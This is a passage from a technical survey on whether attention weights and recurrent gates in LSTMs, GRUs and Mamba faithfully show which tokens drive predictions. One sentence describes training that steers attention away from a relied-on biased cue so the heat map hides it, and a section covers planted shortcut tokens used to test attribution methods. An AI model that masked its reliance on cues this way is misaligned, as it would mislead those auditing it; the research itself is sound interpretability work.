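| Dataset | BiLSTM, own weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, own weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
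|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and on three of the four datasets it did much worse with the adversary's weights. Ordinary attention weights evidently tend to mark words that are useful for the task, which fits the good results for attention in Madsen and colleagues' retraining test. But this is not evidence that the BiLSTM's own prediction depended on those words. The BiLSTM also processes the whole text before it sets the weights, so the weights themselves may carry part of the answer, as *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* warned.

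The adversary is a complete network, trained on all the texts, so it meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection. Training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original network. TVD, the total variation distance, measures how far the two predictions differ, which for two classes is simply the difference in probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attention weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. The table shows the best adversaries whose weights differed from the original's by more than 0.4 on average, on the scale that ends at 0.69.

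| Dataset | F1 | Change in prediction | Difference in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

With a larger $\lambda$, the difference on IMDB rose to 0.615 and the F1 score was still 0.905. On diabetes, a difference of 0.646 came with a larger drop in the F1 score, to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the per-text search greatly exaggerates how easily one can manipulate attention, but they confirm that networks with very different weights can make nearly the same predictions. They recommend caution to anyone who wants attention to give one true, faithful account of a prediction.

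Two networks with different attention weights may work differently, and each network's weights could explain its own predictions. Training an adversary therefore can't refute the claim that a particular network's weights are faithful. Serrano and Smith's removals are better evidence because they test a network using its own states.

### Why recurrent states make the weights interchangeable

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, give a short derivation that explains much of the dispute. The weights add up to 1, so one can move a linear classifier inside the sum. Its score before the final sigmoid is

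$$w \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\, (w \cdot h_t + b) = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$$

where $s_t$ is the score that the classifier would give if all the weight were on word $t$. The final score is an average of the $s_t$, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them.

Suppose a BiLSTM reads "a dull film" and the scores for a negative review are 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0. The probability of "negative" is then between 0.870 and 0.891, whatever the attention weights are. If each state contained only its own word, the scores might be 0, 6 and 0. The weights would then matter much more, because a weight of 0.5 on "dull" would give a probability of 0.953 and a weight of 0.2 would give 0.769.

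Trained BiLSTMs often resemble the first network. When Tutek and Šnajder put all the attention weight on one word at a time in an SST sentence, most words gave nearly the same probability as the full prediction. Averaged over words, this probability was 0.71 on SST and 0.89 on AG News. The state at a neutral word can evidently contain the answer. If the heat map highlights that word, its state may well have mattered, but the word itself may not have.

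Mohankumar and colleagues looked at the directions of the states. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each state and the mean of all states in the text:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \cos\Big(h_t,\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_k h_k\Big)$$

The conicity of the states ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 in ordinary LSTMs, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors in random directions. Mohankumar and colleagues describe the states as very similar to each other, which is somewhat too strong. If all the states have the same length and the text is long, the average cosine between two states is the square of the conicity, which gives 0.18 to 0.59. The states clearly have a common direction, but they are far from identical. A two-class prediction also depends on only one direction in the state, so the spread of the scores $s_t$ is more relevant than the conicity.

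To separate the states, Mohankumar and colleagues added conicity, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. On IMDB, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell most on CNN, from 63.1% to 58.2%. Shuffling the attention weights changed the new networks' predictions much more than in the originals, and the class usually changed after fewer removals. The correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp reviews and from 0.16 to 0.70 on the bAbI task with two facts, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

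They also built an LSTM that enforces separation instead of rewarding it, by subtracting from each new state its component along the sum of the earlier states. Accuracy rose from 40.1% to 56.1% on the bAbI task with two facts, but fell from 63.1% to 54.3% on CNN.

The heat maps look more sensible after training for diversity. On Yelp, ordinary LSTMs put 28.6% of their attention weight on punctuation, which made up only 11.0% of the text. Training for diversity reduced that share to 3.1%. Human judges preferred the new heat maps for 72% of Yelp reviews and 99% of the questions in the simplest bAbI task. These preferences are evidence only that the heat maps are plausible. The faster changes of class are better evidence that the weights came to rank the states more faithfully.

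Tutek and Šnajder tied each state to its word instead. They penalised the squared distance between the state $h_t$ and the word vector $e_t$, averaged over the text:

$$\frac{\delta}{T} \sum_t \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows F1 scores as percentages and how many points the networks lost when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights.

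| Dataset | Ordinary, F1 | Ordinary, loss from shuffling | Tied, F1 | Tied, loss from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

A large drop in performance shows that the prediction depends on the weights, but not that the weights rank the words correctly. The tied network's F1 score on IMDB fell to 30.9 with equal weights, although random guessing would give about 50. The network must have assigned most reviews to the negative class, which suggests that the unfamiliar weights had shifted all its scores in one direction. Tutek and Šnajder also define faithful weights as those on words that a human reader would consider relevant, a property that Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

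In a preliminary experiment, they stacked several LSTM layers below the attention layer. On SST, shuffling lowered the ordinary network's score by 5.0 points with one layer, 1.2 with two and 0.7 with three. More layers give the words more opportunity to mix, so this result fits their account.

Training can also make attention weights hide which words a network relies on. Tutek and Šnajder cite work by Pruthi and others in which an extra term in training steers attention away from chosen words while accuracy stays the same. A network that relies on a biased cue could then produce a heat map in which the cue hardly shows.

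### Does attention explain little because it is a gate?

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, offer a different diagnosis, which would be bad news for gates. They start from a gated layer of the form

$$f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

where $X$ holds the states. If $f$ leaves the states unchanged, $g$ computes the attention score of each state, and softmax replaces the sigmoid, this becomes attention over a single text. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that in such tasks the weights are a gating unit and do not reflect the reasoning behind the prediction. With two texts, or in translation, the weights also depend on something else, such as the question or the translation so far. There, they argue, attention is not a gate and does explain the prediction.

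They tested this by replacing the learned weights. The table shows accuracy for classification and question answering and BLEU scores for translation, with the change after each replacement. MultiNLI, like SNLI, consists of premises and hypotheses.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights, in training and testing | Equal weights, in testing only | Shuffled weights, in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
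| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Translation, Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| Translation, News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

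The design of the networks can explain the contrast between one text and two without reference to the gates. In the networks for two texts, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the states of one text, which for SNLI is the premise. The hypothesis affects the prediction only through the attention weights, so a network with equal weights has no information about the hypothesis. Its accuracy is 75.7 − 41.8 = 33.9% on SNLI and 34.5% on MultiNLI, about the same as guessing among three answers. The experiment therefore shows that these networks need the attention weights to use the second text, but it doesn't show that the weights measure how much each word of the premise matters.

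Translation is a better test because the decoder still receives an average of the source states when the weights are equal. Even when trained with equal weights, the model lost a third of its BLEU score on Multi30k and more than two thirds on News Commentary. Attention clearly helps translation, since the decoder needs different source words at each step. But the drop in BLEU doesn't show whether the source words with larger weights matter more.

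The inference from "is a gate" to "explains little" is also weak, because the trouble comes mainly from the mixed states. Attention that uses a second text can still be a gate, since a gate can take a second text as input, as Raiman and Sidor's fact gates do with the question. In Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, attention over a single text has the same gate-like form as in the BiLSTM, yet its correlation with gradients is between 0.65 and 0.81. If the form of the weights were the problem, changing the encoder would not help. The training changes by Mohankumar and colleagues and by Tutek and Šnajder also keep the form of attention the same, yet they make the predictions depend on it more.

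The correlations between attention and gradients are also no higher for tasks with two texts. In the BiLSTMs, $\tau$ was 0.36 to 0.42 on SNLI, 0.20 on CNN and 0.17 to 0.30 on bAbI, no higher than for most single texts. Mohankumar and colleagues found higher correlations using Pearson's measure, but those were not consistently higher for two texts either.

Vashishth and colleagues also had people judge whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant. For the IMDB film reviews, the judges approved 84% of the heat maps with learned weights and 12% of those with shuffled weights, but shuffling only lowered the network's accuracy from 91% to 84%. For bAbI, shuffling lowered approval from 98.5% to 22% and accuracy from 98% to 24%. The film-review heat maps with learned weights looked right even though the network's predictions hardly depended on those weights.

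Attention between two texts doesn't always look right either. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) examined SNLI pairs in which the premise implies the hypothesis and people had highlighted the words that justify the answer. The network encodes both sentences with a BiLSTM and computes attention from each sentence to a summary of the other. As a simple standard, the researchers scored each word by how similar its vector was to those of the words in the other sentence, and counted it as important if the score exceeded a threshold.

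They measured agreement with this standard by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random important word ranks above a random unimportant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.634 for the human highlights and 0.522 for attention with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.645 and 0.571 with a threshold of 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attention is only loosely related to a plausible explanation, partly because it spreads over many unimportant words. They did not test whether attention is faithful. The network could have relied on the words marked unimportant, particularly since SNLI contains accidental regularities that let a model guess the answer from the hypothesis alone.

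### A weight without a sign

An attention weight can mislead even when it is high on a word that does influence the prediction, because it doesn't show in which direction the word pushes. Vashishth and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film great and adds that it is "too bad" it isn't available on home video. The highest weights are on "great", "too" and "bad", although "great" is positive and "too bad" is negative.

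Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) turned this into a test in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They erase the word whose score has the largest absolute value and measure the drop in the network's confidence in its predicted class. If the score and the drop have opposite signs, the explanation fails the test. Attention weights are never negative, so they fail whenever erasing the top word makes the network more confident.

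Suppose a network without any mixing reads a review with two words that matter, "good" and "dull". Their scores for the negative class are −2 and 4, and their attention weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The total is 0.55 × (−2) + 0.45 × 4 = 0.7, which gives a probability of 0.668 for "negative". Without "good", all the weight goes to "dull", and the probability rises to 0.982. A heat map of the weights would give "good" the strongest colour, and a reader would take it as a reason the network classified the review as negative, although it lowered that probability. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives −1.1 for "good" and 1.8 for "dull", which ranks "dull" first and correctly shows that it pushes the result towards "negative".

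Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine explanation methods, using six tasks and several kinds of network, including LSTMs with attention. They removed words in three ways, by deleting them, masking them or setting their attention weights to 0, and averaged the results. Raw attention and other methods that give no negative scores did worst. Multiplying attention by its gradient greatly reduced the number of violations, and in some cases the method passed the test. More complex networks had more violations.

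Whether a violation is an error depends on what the colours are supposed to mean. "Good" did matter in the example, so a heat map that is meant only to mark influential words is correct. It is wrong when read as a list of reasons for the prediction, which is how most people read it. The comprehensiveness score has the same problem, because removing words that oppose the predicted class lowers it, so an unsigned ranking can score badly even if it finds the most influential words. The violation test checks only the sign of the top word's effect, so a method that always picked a word with a tiny effect in the right direction would pass.

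### From attention weights to gates

Whether the mixing of states affects a gate depends on the gate's layer. In the first layer of an LSTM that reads from left to right, no later word affects what the input gate scales. In a higher layer, the input at each position is already a state of the layer below, so colouring the words by that layer's gates repeats the error of the attention heat map. The same is true of Wang and Jiang's match-LSTM, whose inputs come from LSTMs that have already read other words.

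The high correlations for averaging encoders don't carry over to gates. In an averaging encoder, the attention weight multiplies a vector that belongs to one word, and only a linear classifier follows. With attention over a BiLSTM, the weighted vector doesn't belong to one word alone. Raiman and Sidor's word gate does multiply a single word's vector, but a whole LSTM processes the result before the network makes its prediction.

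Attention on punctuation is not a good guide to gates either. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so a network must put weight somewhere even if no state is relevant. Gates have no such constraint, so a half-open gate at a comma needs a different explanation.

Shuffling gates would be a less informative experiment than shuffling attention weights. Moving an LSTM's input gate values to other words changes the cell at every step, which changes all the later gates unless they are held at their recorded values. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to separating weights from the network that computes them therefore applies more strongly to gates. Even a large effect would not support the ranking claim. The two versions of "dull film overall" compute the same score, although their gate values rank the words in opposite orders. Shuffling the gates would change the score in both, so the change can't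 show which ranking is right.

LSTMs can classify texts almost as well with equal attention weights as with learned ones, but Levy and colleagues found that they do much worse without gates. So one can't dismiss gates as unnecessary, as Wiegreffe and Pinter dismissed attention on the news tasks. But the attention weights on SNLI show that a component can be necessary without marking the important words.

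Recent work on transformers also distinguishes where information is routed from whether the model uses it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models instructed not to use a particular word. In cases where the model was very likely to use the word without the instruction, average attention to the word's mention in the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't. The paper treats attention as a sign of routing only, and a gate value is a routing signal in the same sense.

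Input gates, like attention weights, don't show the sign of a word's contribution. The same remedy works for gates, because multiplying an input gate by its gradient gives the word's signed contribution $C_t$ to the weighted sum.

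## Do gates find the right tokens when the right tokens are known?

When a gate opens at an unexpected word in a film review, the network may rely on that word, or the gate may be a poor guide to the prediction. Researchers can find out which by designing a task in which only certain tokens (elements of the sequence, such as words or digits) affect the correct answer. If a network gets new sequences right, its predictions must depend on those tokens, and researchers can check whether its gates open at them.

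### Two tokens among ninety-eight distractors

Fan used a task of this kind to study how networks learn to use their gates. Each sequence is a string of digits in which the first and last are 0 or 1 and the rest are distractors from 2 to 9. The label is the XOR of the first and last digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Neither digit predicts the label by itself, but changing either one reverses it. A network that classifies all such sequences correctly must change its prediction when the first digit changes from 0 to 1, and keep it when a 5 in the middle changes to a 7. So if a network's accuracy is high, we know how replacing a token would affect its prediction without running the erasure test.

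Fan trained 10-unit GRUs on 2,000 sequences. In one version, the informative digits were at the two ends of every training sequence. In the other, 40% of the training sequences were what Fan calls short-dependency samples, with both informative digits among the last ten tokens. Fan tested both versions on classifying new sequences with the informative digits at the two ends. The gates learned only from the label of the whole sequence, unlike the fact gates on bAbI.

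For sequences of 100 tokens, Fan plotted the gates of one GRU trained with short-dependency samples and one trained without them. In the first, validation accuracy rose sharply partway through training. Its average update gate fell at the informative digits, 0 and 1, and rose at the distractors, so the network wrote new content at 0 and 1 and mostly copied its old state elsewhere. In the second, training accuracy rose but validation accuracy stayed near chance, and the gates did not clearly separate informative digits from distractors.

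Fan also measured how far the state moves at each token, which is a better test than the gate alone. Rearranging the GRU's equation gives

$$h_t - h_{t-1} = (1 - z_t) \odot (\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1})$$

A GRU can therefore ignore a distractor in two ways. It can set the update gate $z_t$ close to 1, or compute a candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ that equals the old state, in which case the gate value makes no difference. In the successful run, the state changed little at distractors and much more at 0 and 1. In the other run, the state changed at least as much at distractors as at the informative digits.

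Fan explains the failure by the signal that trains the gates. If $L$ is the prediction error, the gradient for the update gate is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} \odot (h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t)$$

and its first factor has to pass back through every later step. If each step weakened the signal by 10%, only 0.003% of it would reach the first of 100 tokens, while 39% would reach the tenth from the end. In the run without short-dependency samples, the largest gradient that Fan recorded at the first token was many orders of magnitude smaller than at the last. With them, large gradients reached every position at some point in training. A gate can thus fail to open at a decisive token because the network never received a usable signal to learn from.

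The gates of the unsuccessful GRU may still be faithful, even though they don't favour 0 and 1. The network did well on its training sequences but no better than chance on new ones, so it had probably memorised sequences, and it may have used the distractors to recognise them. Only a network that solves the task has to depend on the tokens that a correct solution needs.

The gate evidence is thin because the gate plots come from one representative pair of runs, although Fan repeated the accuracy experiments 25 times for each network type and length. Fan also didn't erase tokens or force gates to other values, so the plots don't show that the low gates at the digits 0 and 1 caused the correct predictions. In an LSTM that learned the task, the forget gate tended to rise at distractors, but its values at the informative digits were hard to interpret. Fan attributes this to the other gates and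 the candidate also affecting each update. The changes in the LSTM's state still separated informative digits from distractors.

The task is also easy for a gate in one respect, because 0 and 1 always matter and the other digits never do. A gate that responded only to the current digit could produce the same plots. In natural text, how much a word matters depends on the sentence it appears in, and Fan's task can't show whether gates track that.

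Fan's last experiment suggests that networks learn when to copy their state separately from when to write to it. It adds a second pair of informative digits, 2 and 3, and gives short-dependency samples only for that pair. GRUs and LSTMs also improved on sequences with 0 and 1, but less than when both pairs had such samples. Fan suggests that copying the state across distractors carries over because both pairs share the same distractors, but the network must still learn when to write 0 and 1. If so, the update gates should be high at distractors in both kinds of sequence and fall less reliably at 0 and 1 than at 2 and 3. Fan reports only accuracy for this experiment, so this prediction is untested.

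### Position or content

In the adding task, a network has to find the two marked numbers in a sequence and output their sum. Campos and colleagues gave Skip RNN sequences of 50 numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, each with a marker that was 1 for the two numbers to be added and 0 for the rest. One marked number was always among the first five and the other among the last 25, so the 20 positions in between, 40% of the sequence, never held one.

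With a small penalty for each update, the LSTM version read 53.9% of the sequence and the GRU version 50.7%. Both solved the task, and Campos and colleagues observed that networks with few updates never missed a marked number. Most of the skipped numbers were in the middle stretch or after the second marked number.

The skips in the middle must be based on position. Skip RNN computes its skips from the state before the skipped numbers, so it can't skip a number because that number is unmarked. It must have learned that no marked numbers occur for some time after the start. If the second marked number were moved into the middle of a test sequence, the network would probably often miss it.

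Position can't explain all the skips, however. A fixed schedule that never misses a marked number has to read the first five positions and the last 25, which is 60% of the sequence, and both networks read less. They could not have got away with a slightly incomplete schedule either. Campos and colleagues counted the task as solved only if the mean squared error was below a hundredth of the variance of the correct sums, which is about 0.0017. A schedule that left out just one of the last 25 positions would miss the second marked number in 4% of sequences. The best guess for an unseen number is 0, with an average squared error of 1/12, so these misses alone would add

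$$0.04 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.0033$$

to the mean squared error, twice the limit. The networks must therefore have used what they had read, and the obvious way is to skip more once they have found the second marked number. Campos and colleagues also cite these late skips as evidence that the network responds to its input and hasn't just learned a bias in the data.

The same arithmetic explains why an ordinary GRU failed when it skipped only 2% of the numbers at random. It missed each of the two marked numbers 2% of the time, which again adds 0.0033 to the error.

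The result is less impressive as a guide to which numbers matter. The networks read about 26 numbers to find two, so if we highlighted every number they read, only 8% would be the right ones, compared with 4% if we highlighted the whole sequence. Even a network with a perfect skip gate would have to read 16 on average, three to find the first marked number and 13 to find the second, because the markers' positions aren't known in advance. An update in Skip RNN means at most that something useful might have been there. Without the penalty, the GRU version also solved the task, but read 97.9% of the sequence. The network separates marked from unmarked numbers after the skip gate, in the GRU or LSTM, whose gates Campos and colleagues don't show.

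### Following one unit from subject to verb

Subject-verb agreement is a natural-language task in which grammar determines the relevant word. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the form "greets" depends on "boy", not "cars". Lakretz and colleagues found two units in their language model, one for singular subjects and one for plural subjects. These units provide the best example of gates that open at the right word.

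At "boy", the singular unit's forget gate is low, which clears the cell for a candidate that encodes the noun's number. The input gate then stays closed and the forget gate stays high, so the stored value is kept through "cars". Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the value reaches the output layer. The stored value and the unit's output weights to singular verb forms are both negative, so their product makes a singular verb more likely.

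The real gates follow this textbook sequence, except that the input gate doesn't close completely at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

A plot of this one unit shows when the network stores a word's information, how long it keeps it and when it uses it, which an average over the layer does not. The output weights add the direction of the effect. But interpreting the unit's gates requires knowing what the unit does. When the subject is plural, for example, the singular unit's input gate stays closed at the subject, even though that word determines the verb's number, and the plural unit stores the number instead.

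One also has to find the right unit first, and among 1,300 units, a few are likely to have tidy-looking gates by chance. Lakretz and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the two units for the effect of disabling them, not for how their gates looked. Disabling the singular unit cut accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun before the verb, but changed it by less than ten points on sentences with plural subjects. This result confirms that the predictions depend on the unit, but it doesn't test the input gate separately, because the unit's whole output was set to zero. Forcing the input gate shut at "boy" would test the gate itself.

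On sentences taken from real text, disabling the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while disabling the singular unit had no comparable effect. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that carefully constructed sentences are needed to see what the units do. A unit's role in constructed sentences may therefore differ from its role in ordinary ones.

To find what controls the gates, Lakretz and colleagues also searched for units whose activity reflects the structure of the sentence. They found one that becomes more active between subject and verb and less active right after the verb. It has strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative connections to their input gates, so while it is active, the number units keep what they have stored and block input from new nouns. Its output weights don't separate singular from plural verbs. Words that keep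 this unit active can thus influence the verb through the gates of other units, much like "not" in the "not good" illustration. The evidence for this link comes from the weights and the timing. They disabled the syntax units as a group, which reduced accuracy on most kinds of sentences with a noun between subject and verb, but they did not cut only the connections to the gates.

Even gates that open at the right word can mislead us about why the network made a mistake. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two number units almost always favour the correct verb form, even when the network chooses the wrong one. They suspect that ten other units, which store the number of the most recent noun, interfere. If the network writes "the boy near the cars greet", the singular unit's gates will probably still point to "boy", although "cars" may have caused the error.

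### Masks fitted after training

Nothing in the training of an LSTM or GRU requires a closed gate to mean that the prediction doesn't need the word. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, fit gates that do have this meaning to a network that is already trained. Their method, DiffMask, uses small classifiers that read the network's own internal states and compute a mask $z_i$ for each word. The network then runs again on

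$$\hat{x}_i = z_i\, x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$$

where $b$ is a learned vector that stands for a missing word. Training adjusts the classifiers and $b$ to

$$\text{minimise the number of words with } z_i \neq 0, \quad \text{subject to } D(y \,\|\, \hat{y}) \leq m$$

Here $D$ measures how far the new prediction $\hat{y}$ is from the original $y$, and $m$ is the largest difference allowed. The masks are partly random during training and can be exactly 0, like the gates of the selector by Bastings, Aziz and Titov. A word's score is the probability that its mask is not 0. Because the network doesn't change, it can't learn to infer an answer from the pattern of the masks, unlike a classifier trained together with a selector.

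Erasure also looks for words whose removal doesn't change the prediction, but De Cao and colleagues argue that it suffers from hindsight bias, because a word may turn out to be unnecessary even though the network used it to reach its answer. They demonstrate this with a task in which a network receives a list of digits and has to determine whether it contains more of one given digit than another, such as more 8s than 1s.

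If a list has three 8s, one 1 and some other digits, removing any single digit leaves the answer at "yes", so a test that only checks whether the answer changes finds no important digit. A search for the smallest sufficient set keeps a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s also gives "yes". Neither result shows that the network counted both the 8s and the 1s, which it must have done to get more than 99% of new lists right.

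The network for this task has a layer that combines each digit with the question, followed by a GRU. De Cao and colleagues plotted the first layer's output states and found that those for the two digits named in the question were clearly separate from the others. They concluded that the GRU does the counting and that a faithful explanation should give equal credit to every 8 and every 1, and none to the other digits. They then used Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 is a perfect match, to measure how far each method was from this. DiffMask scored 0.00, exact erasure and integrated gradients both scored 0.27, and two other methods that learn what to remove scored 0.18 and 0.24.

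This success depends on using the same classifiers for all texts and giving them only the network's states up to a chosen layer. If they get just the digits, before the network has combined them with the question, they have to keep every digit. With the states from one layer later, they can drop everything except the 8s and 1s. When De Cao and colleagues instead fitted masks separately to each text in a question-answering task, the result resembled erasure.

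The comparison favours DiffMask somewhat, because the correct answer comes from the same states that its classifiers read. A trained classifier might also pick up information in the states that the network never uses.

De Cao and colleagues studied a GRU for which the correct explanation was known, but they didn't compare its update gates with that explanation. It isn't obvious that the two would match. When the GRU reads a digit that doesn't matter, such as a 3, it has to leave its count unchanged, and it can do so with a high update gate or with a candidate equal to the old state. The gates would separate the digits that matter from the others only in the first case.

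### Planted words in real text

Digit tasks lack most of what makes text difficult. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, therefore planted artificial words in real texts. They used film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and added 20% more examples whose labels depended only on the planted words. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

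- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a second special token is also present.
- Two tokens determine the label by their order.

They trained bidirectional LSTMs and BERT models on the mixed data and checked that the models used the shortcuts. On new texts with planted words, these models were all at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points. The results were similar when the shortcut always contradicted the original label, so that the rest of the text supported the wrong answer.

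The table shows what percentage of the planted tokens each attribution method ranked in first place for a single token, or in the first two places for a pair. The ranges cover the three datasets. LIME masks random words in many copies of a text and fits a linear model to the network's predictions for those copies.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
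|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 37–100 | 50–54 | 51–56 | 99 | 87–99 | 96–100 |
| Gradient × input | 100 | 35–76 | 81–92 | 29–59 | 35–58 | 31–50 |
| Integrated gradients | 99–100 | 67–95 | 80–95 | 29–59 | 35–58 | 31–50 |
| LIME | 100 | 66–85 | 66–85 | 98–100 | 59–88 | 71–78 |

Gradient size finds the shortcut tokens almost perfectly for BERT but badly for the LSTM, while gradient × input does much better for the LSTM than for BERT. A method that always finds the token in a one-token shortcut can still miss many tokens when the shortcut needs two. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues conclude that success with one type of network or shortcut doesn't carry over to others, though each result comes from a single training run. By the same reasoning, the tidy update gates in Fan's GRU are weak evidence about an LSTM that reads reviews.

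Some of the low scores for two-token shortcuts may reflect what the network learned rather than errors in the methods. In the test texts for the second kind of shortcut, both special tokens are always present, so a network could ignore one of them and be just as accurate. A method that ranked the ignored token low would then be faithful. To discourage the network from ignoring a token, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues also put one of the two tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the label, but their accuracy checks can't show whether this worked.

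They didn't test gates, although their LSTMs would be well suited to it. The planted tokens are frequent in the training data, so a gate that only opened at uncommon words wouldn't be expected to open at them. One could rank the words by input gate value, count how often the planted tokens come first, and compare that with the count for gradient × input, which is hard to beat on a single token.

Success in such a test would not show whether gates find the right words in natural text. A planted token determines the label by itself, whereas the evidence in a real review is usually spread over many words that are weaker, partly redundant or contradictory. A gate could open reliably at the strong signal and not at the weak ones. The test also checks only whether the planted tokens rank first. No correct order is known for the rest of the text, so the test can support the dependence claim but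 not the ranking claim.

The second kind of shortcut also shows a limitation of gates that training can't remove. Suppose a one-layer forward LSTM reads the token that determines the label, and the second special token comes 30 words later. The first token would be irrelevant if the second never came, but its input gate has the same value either way, because the network sets it before reading the rest of the text. If the gate opens, it marks an irrelevant token in every text without the second one, and if it stays closed, it misses the decisive token in every text that has both. Scores computed after the whole text, such as gradient × input, don't have this limitation. Detecting it in gates would require some test texts with only one of the two tokens, since a gate that opened at every special token would otherwise get a perfect score.

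## Do the gates of Mamba and other current recurrent models mark important tokens?

Mamba, one of the leading recurrent alternatives to the transformer, sets its gates for a token before it reads the rest of the text, as a forward LSTM does. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) designed the gate to let the model filter out irrelevant tokens and keep relevant ones over long distances. Other researchers soon used the gate as an importance score to choose which tokens could be removed. Their experiments remove tokens by gate value and measure how much the model's performance drops. Such evidence hardly exists for LSTMs.

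### A step size that works as a gate

A Mamba model is a stack of layers, and each layer represents a token as a vector. Every entry of that vector, or channel, has its own small recurrence. For a channel with the value $x_t$ at token $t$ and the state $h_t$, it is

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A} \odot h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t \cdot h_t$$

$A$ contains one negative number for each entry of the state and is the same for all tokens. The layer computes the write vector $B_t$, the read vector $C_t$ and the step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token. The step size is $\Delta_t = \ln(1 + e^{s_t})$, where $s_t$ is a linear function of the token's vector. The step size is always positive and can exceed 1.

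Gu and Dao show how the step size relates to an ordinary gate. Suppose the state has a single entry, $A$ is −1 and $B$ is 1. If one also replaces the factor $\Delta_t$ in the write term with the exact expression it approximates, $1 - e^{-\Delta_t}$, the recurrence becomes

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\, x_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(s_t)$$

because $e^{-\Delta_t} = 1/(1 + e^{s_t}) = 1 - \sigma(s_t)$. The share of the old state that remains, $e^{-\Delta_t}$, corresponds to a GRU's update gate. A score of −3 gives a Δ of 0.05 and keeps 95% of the state, and a score of 3 gives a Δ of 3.05 and keeps 5%. A small Δ thus keeps the state and discounts the token, while a large Δ nearly resets the state in favour of the token.

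Mamba therefore shares the GRU's ambiguity, since a large Δ may serve only to clear old content. Gu and Dao give the example of unrelated documents joined into one sequence, where the model can use a large Δ to clear its state at the boundary.

Unlike a GRU's gates, Δ does not depend on the previous state. In the first layer, a short convolution mixes each token with a few neighbours, and Δ depends only on the result, so the same phrase gets the same Δ wherever it occurs. In higher layers, Δ can also depend on context that the lower layers have added to the token's vector.

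In one of Gu and Dao's tests, a model has to copy the coloured tokens from a sequence with random numbers of blanks between them. A simple model with the same Δ, $B$ and $C$ for all tokens scored 18.3%, and one that computed them from each token scored 97.0%. The model evidently needs this selection, much as an LSTM needs its gates. But the result doesn't show that Δ is large at the coloured tokens, since the model can also exclude a blank by making its write vector zero.

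### What else determines a token's contribution

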